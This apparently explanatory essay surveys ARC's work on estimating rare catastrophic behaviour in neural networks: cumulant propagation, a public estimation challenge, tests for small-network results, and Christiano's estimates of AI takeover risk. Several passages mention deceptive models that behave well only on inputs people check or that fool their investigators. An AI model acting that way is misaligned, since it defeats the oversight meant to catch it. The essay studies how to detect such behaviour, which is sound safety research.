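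Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask for more in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that such a proof is only as good as its world model, and doubts that anyone can model the physical world precisely enough for strong guarantees about the threats people worry about most.

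Research on small networks can help only with the verifier. It also makes the rest of the problem look easier than it is, because modular addition has an exact rule for which answers are correct, and we have no comparable rule for whether a page of chemistry advice is dangerous. ARC suggests using other AI systems as the rule C, to investigate each output. That would make the statement precise, but ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its investigators could fool them.

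### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove such statements about large networks, so it wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe instead. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so someone who ran the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately and multiply the results, which ARC says would take about 3 million runs in total.

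A million runs per condition gives only a rough estimate, because each condition would occur once on average, and 37% of the time it would not occur at all. With 100 million runs per condition, the typical error in each estimate would fall to about 10%, and the total number of runs would still be far below 10¹⁸.

However, the method depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they are slightly linked, so that all three hold on one input in a trillion, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is a million times too low, and a few hundred million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. The researchers therefore need a reason, based on how the model works, to believe that the conditions are independent.

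### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture is that knowledge of a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. For every architecture, it says, there is an estimator that takes the network's weights and an explanation of them, which can be about as long as the weights themselves. Given as much computation as N runs of the network, its estimate of the average output satisfies

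(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance of the output / N

The right-hand side is the average squared error from N random runs. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person, and ARC expects it to be in a formal language and possibly as hard to read as the network.

The estimator must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this, but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose an analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 checked inputs. Someone relying on sampling would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator may correct its figure only for those 100 inputs, unless it is given an explanation of why the output is 1 elsewhere too. The rule is strict because a deceptive model could behave well only on the inputs that people check.

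An "explanation" could simply contain the answer. ARC rules this out by requiring the estimator to be accurate on average over randomly chosen questions about the same network, since a short explanation can't contain all the answers.

Matching sampling would not be enough to detect rare catastrophes. If the true probability is below 1/N, where N is the number of samples, an estimator that always returns zero meets the standard. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling everywhere will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. This claim is separate from the conjecture and matters more for safety.

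Developers also need a way to find the explanation. ARC therefore has a second version of the conjecture, in which a program builds the explanation while the network trains, using about as much computation as the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of training a model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

ARC's stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor, is false. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports several problems where this improvement is possible and a counterexample to the general claim. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The original principle, which only requires matching sampling, is still open.

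### Estimating a random network without running it

ARC's clearest success is with wide MLPs whose weights are random. The goal is to find the network's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, starts with the statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input.

For example, suppose one neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds them to get |x|. If x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, each of the first two neurons has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, so the average of |x| is 0.80. The variance of |x| is 0.36, not the 0.68 that adding the two variances gives, because the two neurons are never active together. The method has to track how pairs of neurons vary together as well as how each varies alone.

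Even the average and variance aren't always enough. A bell curve with the same average and variance as |x| would be negative 9% of the time, but |x| is never negative. Statistics called higher-order cumulants describe such departures from a bell curve. The third cumulant, for instance, measures lopsidedness. Tracking more of them improves the estimate but takes more computation.

For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling needs on the order of n²/ε² operations to reach an error of about ε. ARC proved that its best algorithm needs on the order of n/ε², a factor of n fewer. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

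The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as running the network N times, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. Sampling with the same computation would usually have found no examples.

The method gets worse as networks get deeper. The proof guarantees an advantage over sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough, but the required width may be impractical. ARC also measured arithmetic operations rather than running time, and its unoptimised code was often slower than sampling.

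Training is a bigger problem because the method assumes that activations are close to a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it, while training can make particular complicated departures important. In the Pizza networks, for example, each neuron's output offset is almost exactly twice its input offset. Random weights would almost never have this relationship, so a method designed for random weights would miss the pattern that makes the network add correctly.

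Earlier experiments on trained networks were less successful. Hilton describes tests on transformers with one to four layers, in which the "catastrophe" was that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular rare word. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method had enough computation for about 100,000 runs. The best method based on internal activations did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which uses inputs chosen to make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate for that choice.

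ARC's other successes also involve no training. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) handles problems such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has, and none of these problems has learned parameters.

### A public test of the idea

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these methods. Entrants wrote programs that receive the weights of a random network and estimate the average activation of each neuron in its last layer, within a fixed computing budget. The score, where lower was better, was the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with any share below a tenth counted as a tenth. Any method was allowed, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling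 entirely.

The Phase 1 networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling. They improved on plain sampling mostly by choosing inputs spread evenly in all directions and by skipping neurons that almost never fire.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey by one of the entrants, allows a direct comparison, because one team submitted both kinds of program. Its sampling entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ and its formula-based entry 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about 18 times worse. The sampling entry did use formulas for the first nine layers to correct its final answer, which reduced the error by 18%.

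To measure how much better formulas could get, another team replaced a program's estimates of the averages and covariances with the true values at every layer. The score was 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, less than twice as good as the sampling entry's, even though no real program would have the true values.

In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry reports that formulas stayed ahead of sampling to greater depths in wider networks. Sampling overtook them at about 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, but only beyond 48 layers in networks 1,024 wide. For Phase 2, the organisers switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to make formulas more competitive. In September, while Phase 2 was still running, 504aldo described in *Everything we tried* an entry that used cumulants. It ranked about tenth at the time and scored about 200 times better than sampling.

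Entrants relied heavily on AI, as ARC had encouraged them to. jamesrahenry found that in nearly every write-up from the last days of Phase 1, entrants disclosed that AI agents had largely run the experiments while a person directed and checked them. One entrant, who produced an 82-page report, had never opened a code editor. 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments, but Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code.

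This partly answers Casper's objection that toy problems are easy because a person can guess the solution. AI agents can now do much of the guessing, at least when each guess gets a score. But a better score doesn't always come with an explanation. Two teams found that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times more accurate, and nobody could derive the number. 504aldo nearly halved the error with a shortcut that needs one fitted number per layer, and doesn't know why it works. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in finely tuned constants and AI-written code that nobody can decipher. A constant fitted to random networks may be wrong for a trained one, and without an explanation nobody could predict when.

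### What to ask of a small-network result

The evidence so far suggests six tests:

1. **Does the work grow more slowly than brute force and sampling?** A proof that is faster than running every input may still be slower than running a few thousand. A good method should gain on both as networks grow.
2. **Can a program find the explanation?** Researchers needed years to settle how a few small networks add. They can't repeat this for every part of a frontier model, or for every new version.
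3. **Does the method work on trained networks?** Dangerous behaviour would come from training, so success on random weights is only a start.
4. **Does it work when the network has learned many tasks?** Features then share dimensions, and worst-case errors grow much faster than typical ones.
5. **Does it work on natural data?** Nobody can write down the exact distribution of the requests that a chatbot receives.
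6. **Does it make a prediction about a language model that could turn out to be false?** Otherwise, nobody can tell whether it has carried over.

| Test | Modular addition | Group composition | Wide random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less work than running every input | Yes, for part of the network | Yes | Yes |
| Less work than sampling | No | No | Yes, if wide enough for their depth |
| Automatic | No | No | Yes |
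| Trained networks | Yes | Yes, about half of them | No |
| Many tasks at once | No | No | No |
| Natural data | No | No | No |
| Testable prediction about language models | Yes, and it was partly wrong | Yes, but largely untested | No |

Proof compares less favorably with random sampling than with brute force. Wu and colleagues' proof for permutations of five objects took about as long as running 4,900 of the 14,400 possible inputs, but 59 random inputs without a mistake are enough for 95% confidence that a network is at least 95% accurate. The proof has the advantage of certainty, but it doesn't rule out rare failures, because a guarantee of 95% accuracy allows up to 720 wrong answers.

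Yip and colleagues' error bounds for modular addition take little enough computation to be practical for large networks, but they are too loose to guarantee the right answer. A tighter bound that takes no more computation would be more valuable than another explanation of how the network adds.

Natural data may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer points out that no analysis of a model's weights can reveal how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. He considers this safe because nobody has shaped the world's data to fool people, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. Researchers could therefore learn the data's distribution from samples and then deduce the model's behaviour on it. ARC has spent very little time on this step.

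The modular-addition work does best at predicting how language models work. It led researchers to expect circles in language models, and they found them, but Llama does not add months by moving around a circle. That failed prediction was still useful because it showed which part of the explanation carries over to language models.

Researchers could test the group-composition results in a similar way. A language model that tracks swaps among five cups without writing out intermediate steps might arrange its activations like the corners of the shapes that Wu and colleagues found. If it does, moving the activations from one corner to another should change the reported position of a particular cup. If it doesn't, the mechanism is probably specific to networks trained only on permutations.

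### Christiano's bet

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026 and argued for its plan in *Returning to ARC*. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and wants a fundamentally different approach ready in case they do. ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations of how models behave in training, use them to predict how the models will behave elsewhere, and then train against any bad behavior predicted.

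The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly all of them. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. People have found and explained thousands of mathematical patterns by hand, so if gradient descent (the gradual adjustment of weights in training) can find the mechanisms in a neural network, perhaps it can find their explanations too. Christiano puts the chance that the second assumption is true at "less than 50-50".

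Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

The small networks are mixed evidence for the second bet. Training a network to add modulo 113 takes little computation, yet several research groups needed years to explain such networks. However, people did nearly all of that work, whereas the bet is about automated search. Nobody has yet shown an automated search that explains a trained network well enough to match sampling.

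ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model and to pass that structure to the estimator as advice. But Winer writes that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a huge red flag. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each training step has to preserve the method's accuracy. It expects preserving accuracy through training to be much harder than handling random networks.

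Cryptography suggests another way the plan could fail. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be no more useful than running the model. ARC's answer is to watch training, before anything can hide the structure. An outside inspector who receives only the finished weights could not do this.

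Winer lists other missing pieces. ARC still needs a mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward, which Winer calls the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned that hope into a precise conjecture.

Christiano thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle work all the way to superhuman AI and that people will fail by applying them badly. If so, Christiano objects, improving those methods would do more good. A commenter under the post disagreed, arguing that existing alignment techniques are too immature for anyone to say they would probably work. If the commenter is right, a backup plan is more necessary, but ARC's is no more likely to succeed.

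Modular addition could supply the toy example Winer is looking for. Researchers already know the structure that training produces, and He and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of the network, that a neuron's starting weights largely determine which frequency it learns. Researchers still need a program that detects this structure during training, without being told to look for waves, and uses it to estimate the finished network's error rate with less computation than sampling. A modulus in the millions would make the test meaningful, because there would be trillions of possible sums, too many to run. If the same program then worked unchanged on permutations, that would be better evidence for ARC's second bet than any explanation people have so far found by hand.
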